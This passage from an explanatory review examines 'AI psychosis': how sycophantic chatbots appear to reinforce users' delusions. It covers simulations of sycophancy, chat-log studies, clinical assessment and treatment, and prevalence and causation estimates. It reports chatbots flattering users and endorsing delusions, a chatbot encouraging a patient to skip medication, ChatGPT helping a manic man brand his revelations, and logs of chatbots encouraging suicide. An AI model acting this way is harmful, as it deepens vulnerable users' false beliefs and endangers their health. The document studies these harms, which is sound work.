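These 19 people are far from typical users. They volunteered through a survey, came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, or heard about the study from journalists, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Two people's logs make up nearly half of all the messages. The study also has no comparison group, and the same chatbots may have flattered thousands of users who came to no harm. Jared Moore, who led the work, said cautiously in an interview for Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these episodes.

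### How earlier messages shape later ones

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to test whether the chatbot influenced the user or only echoed them. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades from turn to turn. The model fitted the conversations much better with every path of influence included than with the path from chatbot to user removed.

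The user's messages had a strong effect on the chatbot that faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and on average it raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half.

The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest lasting effect, roughly tripling the odds, on average, that its next message would endorse a delusion. This makes sense because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including any earlier reply that called the user a prophet.

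The study shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's messages, but not that they cause them. A man who has stopped sleeping may write stranger messages every day whatever the chatbot replies. Some of the chatbot's apparent influence on its own later messages may also come from the conversation staying on the same subject. An experiment could separate these explanations, but researchers can't ethically try to give volunteers a delusion.

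A chatbot's memory features could carry an idea from one conversation into the next. Morrin and colleagues think these features reinforced users' conviction in the cases they collected, but this is their interpretation of about 15 accounts, and they did not compare users with and without memory.

The same pull towards consistency is one reason safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Another, Dohnány and colleagues point out, is that companies often test their models on short, scripted exchanges, while a real conversation can go on for days. A model behaves most predictably on text that resembles its training material, and a 1,000-message discussion of a private cosmology resembles very little of it. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten rounds of discussion substantially changed how models responded to a moral dilemma.

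Slow change is also hard to detect. Mehta and colleagues note that some of their conversations seemed to begin as fiction or role play and gradually turned into real belief. Playing along was reasonable at first, and no single message marked the point where the chatbot should have stopped. They suggest testing whether a model can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

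### More time with the chatbot, less with other people

In the chat logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who would have talked for hours anyway may have been more likely to become affectionate.

Studies of ordinary users have the same problem. Dohnány and colleagues cite two, from OpenAI and MIT, that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for much of the link. A socially anxious person might well prefer a chatbot to company because it carries no risk of rejection, and might then spend less time with other people.

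Isolated people have fewer chances to hear ordinary explanations for what worries them. If a woman thinks a stranger on the bus was photographing her, a friend can say that he was probably reading his phone. Tong and colleagues draw on an argument from older psychiatric research that isolation helps maintain psychosis by removing such explanations. Isolation is also dangerous for someone who is suicidal, because a friend or parent who sees them every day may notice a change they haven't mentioned.

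### How agreement can harden a suspicion

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a colleague is tampering with her files. She describes her evidence to a chatbot, which agrees that it looks suspicious, and she treats each agreement as doubling the odds.

| Agreements | Odds that she is right | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
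| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Doubling her odds would be correct if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of those two probabilities. A chatbot that always agrees is equally likely to agree in both cases, so the multiplier is 1, and she should still be 10 per cent confident however many times it agrees.

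Real chatbots sometimes disagree, so their agreement provides a little evidence. If a chatbot agreed automatically 60 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases agreed with 80 per cent of true suspicions and 40 per cent of false ones, it would agree with 92 per cent of true suspicions and 76 per cent of false ones overall. Each agreement would then multiply the odds that her suspicion is true by about 1.2, and five agreements (treated as independent) would justify only 22 per cent confidence in it.

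*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who makes this mistake but otherwise reasons perfectly. The user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds, stating an opinion in each. An impartial chatbot answers with one of two pieces of evidence, chosen at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports that opinion.

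The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting and counted the users who became 99 per cent sure of the false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, compared with half when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misled significantly more users than the impartial one. The sycophantic chatbot pushed users further in whichever direction they already leaned, though it had no goal of convincing them of any particular claim.

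Limiting a chatbot to true facts reduced the number of users it misled, but it still misled some by choosing which facts to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also reduced the number misled, but did not solve the problem. Among warned users, a moderately sycophantic chatbot did more damage than a blatantly sycophantic one, because they soon learned to ignore the blatant one.

This result applies to an ideal reasoner with a single source of information. Brooks had a second source, Gemini, and its answer started to undo his belief. The simulation also explains overconfidence better than it explains delusion, which by definition persists despite good evidence that would lead an ideal reasoner to give up a false belief.

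*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites research in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. Both effects are far less severe than psychosis.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) also simulated users who were already unwell, by having a language model imitate 1,166 people who posted often in Reddit forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices. Over 34 turns with a chatbot, these imitations used more and more delusion-related language, while imitations of people from forums on subjects like cooking and engineering used about the same amount or less. But language models wrote both sides of the conversation, so the increase may partly reflect how such models behave when they interact. Some of the selected forums were also about depersonalisation (feeling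 detached from oneself) or intense daydreaming, neither of which is a delusion.

None of these simulations tested suicidal thinking. The belief that "nothing will ever get better" is partly a prediction, and repeated agreement could make a person more confident in it, as it does with a suspicion about a colleague. But the belief also depends heavily on mood and pain, which the simulations leave out. Chat logs are still the best evidence of harmful replies to suicidal users.

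### Whether the chatbot or the illness comes first

Psychiatrists who accept some version of the loop disagree about where it begins. Morrin and colleagues think the evidence so far points to chatbots reinforcing delusional beliefs rather than causing schizophrenia in people who would otherwise have stayed well. They argue that people prone to psychosis are often quick to see intention behind events, so software that talks like a person may affect them more.

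Olisaeloka and colleagues give more weight to circumstances, and argue that risk arises when a vulnerable person habitually spends long periods alone with an agreeable chatbot. They consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first and drives the heavy use, which then worsens the illness.

A third account, published in June 2026, focuses on the software. Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, reports that psychiatrists in London and Germany call the process an "amplification spiral". They attribute it to three features in combination: chatbots copy the user's way of speaking, produce highly personal content and avoid contradicting people. This explanation is testable, since a company could change one feature at a time and measure the effect.

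Chat logs are poor evidence for choosing between these accounts because they begin when the person starts typing. If someone had been sleeping badly and feeling watched for a month beforehand, the log might not show it. Different accounts may also be right for different patients. Tong and colleagues suspect that published cases mix psychotic illnesses that merely have AI as their subject, psychosis set off by stress connected with AI, mood disorders with AI-themed delusions, and strongly held odd ideas that fall short of psychosis. They say existing reports cannot reliably distinguish these.

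### Radio, television and the internet

In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires connected to the bed. Later patients believed that the radio and the television were sending them special messages. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, describes patients who thought that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts or choosing posts to harass them. Few psychiatrists would conclude that radio caused schizophrenia. If chatbots are the same, they change what delusions are about without changing how many people have them.

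This objection probably explains some cases, especially those of patients who have delusions about AI but rarely use it. It is less convincing when someone spent weeks building the belief in conversation with a chatbot. A man who thought a newsreader was sending him signals had to work out their meaning for himself, and the newsreader never confirmed it. A chatbot can answer "yes, that message was for you", invent a name for his mission and draft his letter to the government. Hudon and Stip add that it mirrors the user's emotions and is available at any hour.

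*AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that psychological treatment combines support with gentle confrontation. A chatbot that only agrees with the user provides just the support. Bluntly contradicting a delusion often fails too, so a chatbot that simply argued might do little better.

Unlike a radio, a chatbot can also respond in ways that help. When Shimgekar and colleagues adjusted the chatbot's replies to how delusional the simulated user's language had become, the increase in delusional language was much smaller.

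## How clinicians assess and treat these patients

Nobody appears to have run a clinical trial of a treatment for AI psychosis. Doctors treat the illness they can diagnose, such as mania, with the usual drugs and therapy. Some now also ask about the patient's chatbot use and try to limit it. Decades of research support the usual treatments, while the advice about chatbots is expert opinion supported by a few case reports.

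### In the emergency department

New delusions can have a physical cause, so doctors look for one early. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several drugs. Staff checked his blood count, kidneys and liver, and tested for inflammation and viral infection. All the results were normal. They did not scan his brain, because he had recently taken drugs and showed no neurological signs.

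Asking about chatbot use can sometimes reveal a physical cause of psychiatric symptoms. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) includes the case of a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who became paranoid and began hallucinating. He had bromide poisoning, having replaced table salt with sodium bromide after a chatbot gave him false information. A doctor who asked only about his beliefs could have missed the poisoning.

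The man in his thirties accepted a sleeping pill and a sedative but refused an antipsychotic. His doctors judged that he lacked the legal capacity to agree to a hospital stay, meaning that he could not understand and weigh the decision. They detained him under a section of the Mental Health Act that allows up to 28 days in hospital for assessment and initial treatment.

### Questions about chatbot use

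*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers interview questions on what AI the patient uses, why, how attached they are to it, whether the chatbot has affected their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. Psychiatric Times (2025) suggests also asking whether the patient has told a chatbot things they have not told their doctor or family. Olisaeloka and colleagues would ask whether heavy use coincides with insomnia, intoxication or stress.

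| Topic | Example question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which chatbots do you use? | A companion chatbot may encourage attachment more than a general assistant |
| Amount | How many hours a day, and has that changed? | A sudden rise may mark the start of an episode |
| Time of day | Do you use it when you can't sleep? | Night-time use may reveal sleep loss |
| Beliefs about it | What do you think you are talking to? | The patient may believe that it is conscious or has special knowledge |
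| Medication | What has it said about your medicines or diagnosis? | The patient may have stopped treatment |
| Suicide | Have you talked to it about suicide, and how did it reply? | The patient may have told nobody else |

The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) reports that many clinicians are curious about patients' chatbot use but don't ask how much or in what pattern patients use chatbots. UCSF Magazine describes a patient with health anxiety who asks ChatGPT about the same aches some 20 times a day. Each reply sensibly tells her that the symptom sounds normal and when to call a doctor. But the constant reassurance may be making her anxiety worse, and a clinician who read only one reply would not see the problem.

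Hudon and colleagues based their questions on the literature and their own judgement, and have not validated them. They do not expect clinicians to ask every patient every question, since someone who uses ChatGPT to summarise lecture notes needs little further questioning. They stress that the questions do not measure the risk of suicide or violence. If a patient has discussed suicide with a chatbot, the clinician should do an ordinary suicide risk assessment.

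### Working out the diagnosis

A delusion about a chatbot can occur in several illnesses, so clinicians rely on the other symptoms and on how the illness develops to make a diagnosis. Signs of mania often point to bipolar disorder. Schizophrenia is more likely if psychotic symptoms continue when the patient's mood is normal. Symptoms that start soon after drug use and clear with abstinence suggest that the drugs caused them.

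Shah and Morrin thought schizophrenia unlikely in their patient because his mood symptoms were prominent, his illness closely followed his drug use, and he continued to recover after he stopped taking an antipsychotic. They could not exclude bipolar disorder. If he became manic again without having used drugs, that would point towards bipolar disorder, so the diagnosis depends on long-term follow-up.

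The role of sleep loss is harder to assess because patients usually receive sedatives or antipsychotics while they catch up on sleep. If the delusions disappear after a few good nights, sleep loss was probably important, but the drugs could also explain the improvement.

Heavy chatbot use may itself be an early symptom, especially at night, when someone who is becoming manic may have nobody else awake to talk to. Someone in early psychosis may be looking for an explanation of strange experiences. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites research showing that people in a first episode often use search engines to ask questions related to their delusions, and notes that chatbots can replace search engines.

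Some overlap between psychosis and generative AI use would occur by chance, because psychotic illnesses often begin at the ages when people use generative AI most. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* adds that people at higher risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways.

Relatives can help establish the order of events. If a man stopped sleeping and began behaving oddly two weeks before his chatbot use increased, the use probably did not start the illness, though it could have made it worse. Whether the illness or the increased use came first, a return to all-night conversations after he has recovered would be a good reason to call the clinic.

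### Reading the conversations with the patient

King, a psychiatrist, told HCPLive (2026) that some patients bring printouts of their chatbot conversations to appointments, and that she usually reads and discusses them with the patient. Sometimes the chatbot's replies support the treatment plan. But when patients tell her that ChatGPT has known them for two years and doesn't think they have schizophrenia, she reviews their symptoms and earlier assessments with them.

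A chatbot conversation can contain things the patient would not think to mention. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. The transcript from the man in his thirties shows him planning to leave his job for a music career and worrying about his safety if his message spread around the world. ChatGPT advised him not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts, but also suggested how to promote and brand his revelations. A clinician who read this during the episode would have known that he might soon embarrass himself in public or give up his income.

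Few clinicians have time to read a patient's full chat log. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged more than 20,000 messages each. At ten seconds a message, reading an average log would take about 57 hours. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest reviewing excerpts with the patient. A clinician might start with the days when the patient's sleep changed, then search for the name of a medicine or for mentions of suicide. But the patient may leave out the most worrying parts, and a passage that looks delusional may have been fiction or role play.

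Patients should be free to refuse to share their chat logs, which may contain medical records, sexual details or secrets about relatives who never agreed to a doctor reading them. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) warns in slides that HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, does not protect the sensitive data that wellness products collect, and that chatbots are not confidential.

Copying a chat log into the medical record would spread any names and confessions in it further. A short summary leaves these out and still gives the next clinician the main facts. Hudon and colleagues' sample note, only a few sentences long, records one to two hours of chatbot use a day for emotional support and problem solving, no reported effect on the patient's important beliefs or treatment decisions, and better coping with anxiety.

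### Treatment and safety planning

In hospital, the man in his thirties agreed to take olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He also took sleep medication, had three sessions with a psychologist and attended occupational and music therapy. Staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan and taught him about the limits of health information from AI. Shah and Morrin compare the ban to reducing harsh noise and light around a patient in an acute episode.

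The ban restricted his right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. Shah and Morrin consider it justified because he lacked capacity to decide about chatbot use, the ban was temporary, and staff kept it under review. He later agreed to continue it at home. At a private unit he refused olanzapine again, but this time the doctors judged that he had capacity and stopped prescribing it. The ban may have helped him, but he had also stopped using recreational drugs, slept properly and received several weeks of treatment.

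Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a less restrictive approach. A 19-year-old with first-episode psychosis had improved little after six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone. He had become secretive and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. A peer-support worker who had gained his trust learned that Noah's replies endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. The drug had seemed ineffective probably at least in part because he wasn't taking it reliably.

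With Noah's and his parents' agreement, the team replaced his tablets with a monthly injection so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take his medicine. They talked about his relationship with the chatbot without arguing about whether he was right, and said they were worried that its advice had put his health at risk. In four weekly sessions, they explained how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users.

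The team and the patient wrote a safety plan together. He would delete his chat history, turn off the memory feature, use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks and rely mainly on an in-person group for people with social anxiety. Deleting the history keeps old delusional material from shaping new replies, but it destroys a record that clinicians may later want to read. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and started to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

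The injections are the best-tested part of this plan, since studies of other patients show that they reduce relapses and help people who miss doses. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for patients who skip doses because of a chatbot. They changed the patient's medication, chatbot use and social life over the same period, so his recovery doesn't show which change mattered most. But his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, which suggests that the medication accounted for much of his recovery.

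No published trial appears to show that asking about chatbots, reading logs, restricting access or explaining sycophancy improves recovery. Some of these measures require few resources and carry little risk, so clinicians can reasonably try them before trials are complete. A ban on chatbot use needs stronger justification because it restricts the patient's freedom and may take away something they find helpful.

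Other recommendations extend ordinary psychiatric care. Olisaeloka and colleagues advise restoring sleep, reducing drug and alcohol use, strengthening contact with other people and teaching families to notice withdrawal and mood changes. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), Morrin and colleagues suggest that patients write a calming message while they are well, to read if they lose touch with reality again.

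A standard safety plan for suicidal patients lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Clinicians could also record in it whom the patient will call in a crisis instead of opening a chatbot.

### What professional bodies recommend

The most detailed guidance is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). It tells clinicians to proactively ask patients about chatbot use, agree on boundaries with them and discuss safer use that fits their treatment and relapse prevention plans. It recommends particular attention to patients with delusions, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder or a history of self-harm. The association says chatbots may support professional treatment but should not replace it. An expert panel wrote the advisory, which says existing research on general-purpose chatbots in mental health does not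 allow strong conclusions.

The same association issued a guide for the public in June 2026. It advises people to check health information with a practitioner and to ask the chatbot to challenge their thinking. This advice may help someone with mild anxiety but is weak protection against a delusion. According to Allan Brooks's lawsuit, ChatGPT kept reassuring him even when he asked directly whether his discoveries were real.

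The American Psychiatric Association said in April 2026 that it was still developing guidance. In its *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 80 per cent of members who responded were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. The association has also published *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, in which Preda, a psychiatrist, recommends starting with safety, clinical assessment and a pause in harmful chatbot use. His framework is not the association's formal guidance.

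Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists does not appear to have issued formal guidance on these patients. Paul Bradley, one of its advisers, says in News Sniffer's *‘Sliding into an abyss’* that chatbots are no substitute for professional care or for a patient's relationship with a doctor. IACP's *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI ‘therapy’* (2026) reports that the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland went further in March 2026, joining two other professional bodies in calling for a ban on AI "therapy".

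### Benefits, and the risk that patients will hide their use

Many clinicians do not want their patients to give up chatbots altogether. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a clinician named Gleim told a psychiatry conference about a patient who used ChatGPT between sessions to get journaling prompts, sort out priorities and practise looking at problems in other ways. The patient remained in psychiatric and psychological care throughout.

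The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 US psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68 per cent had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41 per cent said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. However, 36 per cent reported growing dependence, and 15 per cent reported distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, and the survey's completion rate was only 6.3 per cent. Feeling validated is also not always a benefit, since patients may feel validated when a chatbot supports their delusions.

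Of the psychologists surveyed, 54 per cent were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93 per cent were concerned about certain patients doing so. These views are compatible because a person with mild anxiety who uses a chatbot to practise introducing herself to strangers faces much less danger than someone whose chatbot is telling him to stop his medication.

A strict ban is also difficult to enforce outside hospital, where patients have their own phones. Shaddy Saba, a social work researcher at New York University, warns in Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026) that patients who feel judged will not want to work with their therapists. He suggests telling patients that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether they have tried it and what they found helpful. Tom Insel, a former director of NIMH, calls discussing one's mental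 health with a chatbot "the opposite of therapy", because chatbots flatter people and therapists challenge them. He still wants therapists to ask about it, since people often tell chatbots things they are afraid to tell anyone else, including suicidal thoughts.

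## How common these crises are and whether chatbots cause them

Two studies of health records have found a few dozen patients whose psychiatric symptoms seemed to worsen with chatbot use. OpenAI's estimates imply that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The studies and the estimates could both be right, since they count different things, but neither shows how many of these people would have been well without a chatbot.

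### What health records show

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their records after noticing more new patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two of the researchers then read the notes and discarded accidental matches, which left 73 patients.

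The team classified 28 of the 73 as AI psychosis because chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse. The other 45 formed two comparison groups. Seventeen had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

The 28 cases are 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 mental health patients, or about 1 in 7,700. This probably makes the problem look rarer than it is, because patients without a psychotic disorder could not have counted as cases. If 5 per cent of the patients had such a disorder, for example, the rate among them would be about 1 in 385. The search also missed any chatbot use that went unrecorded.

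Of the 28 patients, 17 (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of the neutral users and 29 per cent of those with delusions about AI. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger when someone is newly ill, and so be more likely to record chatbot use as part of the problem. With only 28 cases, the true share of patients in a first episode could plausibly be from about 42 to 76 per cent.

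A patient having a first psychotic episode may already have been unwell. Twenty-four of the 28 had been outpatients before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The team sorted the cases by the chatbot's role, using categories that Torous and two others proposed. They rated the chatbot an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases and the object of the delusion in six. They rated it a catalyst, meaning that it set off symptoms in someone previously healthy, in only three. Nobody has clinically validated these ratings, and the raters agreed 83 per cent of the time.

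Twenty-four cases (86 per cent) date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, although that time makes up only 57 per cent of the study period, as one would expect if GPT-4o's sycophancy were harmful. But ChatGPT also gained many users in those years and clinicians heard more about AI psychosis, so recorded cases might have risen with any model.

The study's definition of AI psychosis is the biggest problem with using the study as evidence of causation. The raters put patients in the AI psychosis group because their notes suggested that the chatbot had made things worse. Each of the 28 cases therefore already depends on a judgement that the chatbot did harm, and counting the cases can't test whether that judgement is right.

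Østergaard's group had already run a similar search in Denmark. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, covering 53,974 psychiatric patients. Two researchers read the 181 matching notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five.

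The Danish search had no comparison group, and "potentially" harmful is a low standard. The search also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, almost as many as it found with possible harm. Neither count can be turned into a rate, because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Staff are probably also more likely to record a problem than an uneventful chat.

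In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", though he accepts that part of the rise in such notes over time probably reflects greater awareness among staff. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that the news had led him to expect a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. Both accounts could be right, because undetected cases would not reach Torous's clinic.

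Adding up published cases is not a good alternative. Abesadze and colleagues describe their review as an analysis of 35 reported instances, but their 35 sources include opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 students. One source describes a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions whose case ended in a homicide and suicide. These details match Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose case is already known from press reports and court cases. Another source, counted as a single case, is a review of 36 cases from the media, which could easily include him again.

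Searches for psychosis also miss some of the harm. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes people who stop eating and sleeping properly because of an all-important project with a chatbot, and who seem almost manic but have no clear delusion. Some would never be diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, so the Vanderbilt search would have excluded them.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Around 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.15 per cent show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap.

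ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the suicide figure comes to about 1.2 million people a week, as AFP's *OpenAI says a million ChatGPT users talk about suicide* (2025) calculated. The same calculation gives about 560,000 for psychosis and mania.

OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can substantially change the results, and that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms from its software. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors alone would amount to 0.05 per cent of users, most of the estimate for psychosis and mania. It could also miss users who are deluded but calm.

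Even an accurate count would not show how ChatGPT had affected anyone, because people bring their troubles to it, just as they do to search engines and helplines. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* estimates that 4.6 million people in the United States, a little over 1.3 per cent of the population, made a suicide plan in 2024. If each of them had mentioned it to ChatGPT in six different weeks of the year, about 0.15 per cent of the population would have done so in an average week, roughly the same as OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's users live all over the world, but it shows that OpenAI's figure is compatible with users being no more suicidal than other people.

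A year later, Bergson and colleagues were still using OpenAI's estimates for comparison, saying that their own figure of 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent of users and 0.01 per cent of messages. This looks like a coincidence, because the hospital figure is the share of mental health patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are the shares of all users and messages that show possible signs in one week.

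### How many deaths to expect by chance

In 2024, 48,824 people in the United States died by suicide, or about 14 in every 100,000, according to the American Association of Suicidology's *US 2024 Suicide Final Data* (2026). EMARKETER's *ChatGPT nearly doubled its audience in 12 months* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 72.9 million US visitors in January 2026. If they die by suicide at the national rate, about 10,200 of them will do so in a year even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone:

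72,900,000 × 14 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 10,200

An older forecast of 67.7 million monthly users, from EMARKETER's *Most adults aren’t using ChatGPT regularly* (2024), gives about 9,500. The true figure depends on the age, sex and health of ChatGPT's users, but it is certainly in the thousands.

That is about 28 deaths a day. The number of lawsuits in the coordinated California proceeding, 33, is therefore not evidence of harm on its own, and not all of them involve a death. It is also unsurprising to find painful chatbot conversations on the phones of people who have died. Stanford University researchers found that 24 per cent of a representative sample of 2,000 US adults had used language models for mental health purposes. If the same share of the 10,200 people who died had done so, that would be about 2,400 people.

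The same reasoning applies to psychosis. At an assumed rate of 25 new psychotic illnesses per 100,000 people a year, about 18,000 of ChatGPT's US visitors would develop one each year by chance. Some of them would probably have asked a chatbot about their mental health before becoming ill. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites RAND data showing that 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice.

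A log in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is evidence of a dangerous product, whatever the national suicide rate. But because some chatbot users would die by suicide anyway, counting these deaths can't show whether chatbots have made suicide more common.

A small effect would be hard to detect in national statistics either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 2 per cent, about 200 more people would die each year in the United States. That would be a serious harm, but random variation alone would typically move a total of 49,000 by about 220 in either direction. The real total fell by 492 between 2023 and 2024, then rose by nearly 250 in 2025, according to provisional data in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026).

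A large effect of chatbots on suicide would be more likely to show up in national statistics than a small one. AFSP's *National Suicide Rate Remains Stable, Rates Decrease Across Most Racial Groups* (2026) reports that the US suicide rate has changed little since 2019. Among people aged 15 to 34, it fell from 15.9 to 15.2 per 100,000 between 2023 and 2024, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%*. *Proportion of ED Visits for Suspected Suicide Down From 2021 to 2025* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that suspected suicide attempts made up a shrinking share of emergency visits, with some of the largest falls among adolescents.

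These trends make it unlikely that chatbots have caused a big increase in suicide among young people, unless something else was pushing the rate down at the same time. But the trends are mixed, so people can cite different ones to blame chatbots or to clear them. In national surveys, the number of people who said they had attempted suicide in the past year rose by 454,000 between 2021 and 2024.

### Four different causal claims

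People who argue about whether chatbots "cause" psychosis often have in mind different claims about what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

| Claim | What would have happened without the chatbot | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It caused the illness | The person would have stayed well for life | Very weak: a few case reports with short follow-up |
| It triggered an episode | The person would have fallen ill later, or after some other stress | Weak: case reports, and three "catalyst" ratings at Vanderbilt |
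| It worsened an episode | The episode would have been milder or shorter | Moderate: 18 "amplifier" ratings, chat logs and a patient who skipped medication |
| It shaped the content | The delusion would have been just as severe but about something else | Strong: many patients have delusions about AI |

Taylor, who chairs the psychiatry department at Michigan Medicine, compares chatbot use, as a possible trigger, to a first experience of a strong drug, a breakup or a bereavement. Such events can trigger psychosis in someone with an underlying vulnerability. Most people go through them without becoming psychotic, and a vulnerable person who avoids one trigger may later encounter another.

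Whether chatbots cause psychiatric illness or only trigger it matters a great deal for public health. If they only bring forward illnesses that would have happened anyway, making chatbots safer would delay some first episodes but prevent few. The difference may matter little to a patient's family, since a triggered episode can still ruin a life.

### Testing the claim against the cases

Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard make the strongest argument from a single patient, the man in his twenties who became manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. They conclude that chatbots "can lead to development of severe delusions". Several of the tests that doctors use to judge causation support their conclusion, though each leaves some doubt.

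The heavy use came before the severe mania, as would be expected if ChatGPT contributed. But nobody can date the start of the illness exactly. His move from thesis questions to deeply personal ones could have led to the illness or been its first symptom. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* makes a similar point about compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people, all of which may come before an obvious crisis.

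López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford hope chat logs will show whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. Timestamped logs could at least show when someone began typing through the night, but not what happened before the first message.

If chatbots do harm, more use should generally do more harm. The man's use was intense, and surveys have linked heavier use to worse mental health. In the survey of 1,004 Chinese university students that Abesadze and colleagues include, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moderate or severe depression. But a single survey can't show whether the chatbot use or the depression came first. The cases don't clearly show how much use is harmful either. In the review of 36 media cases, the time from first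 exposure to crisis ranged from less than 48 hours to months.

Doctors who suspect a drug of causing a reaction check whether the reaction ends when the patient stops taking it and returns if the patient starts again. The man recovered and was still well seven months after leaving hospital. His recovery suggests that ChatGPT contributed to his illness only if he had stopped using it intensely. Even then, the sedatives he received could explain the recovery, and manic episodes usually end in time. The woman in *You're Not Crazy* comes closest to the second part of the test because she fell ill again after going back to ChatGPT, but her relapse had several other possible causes.

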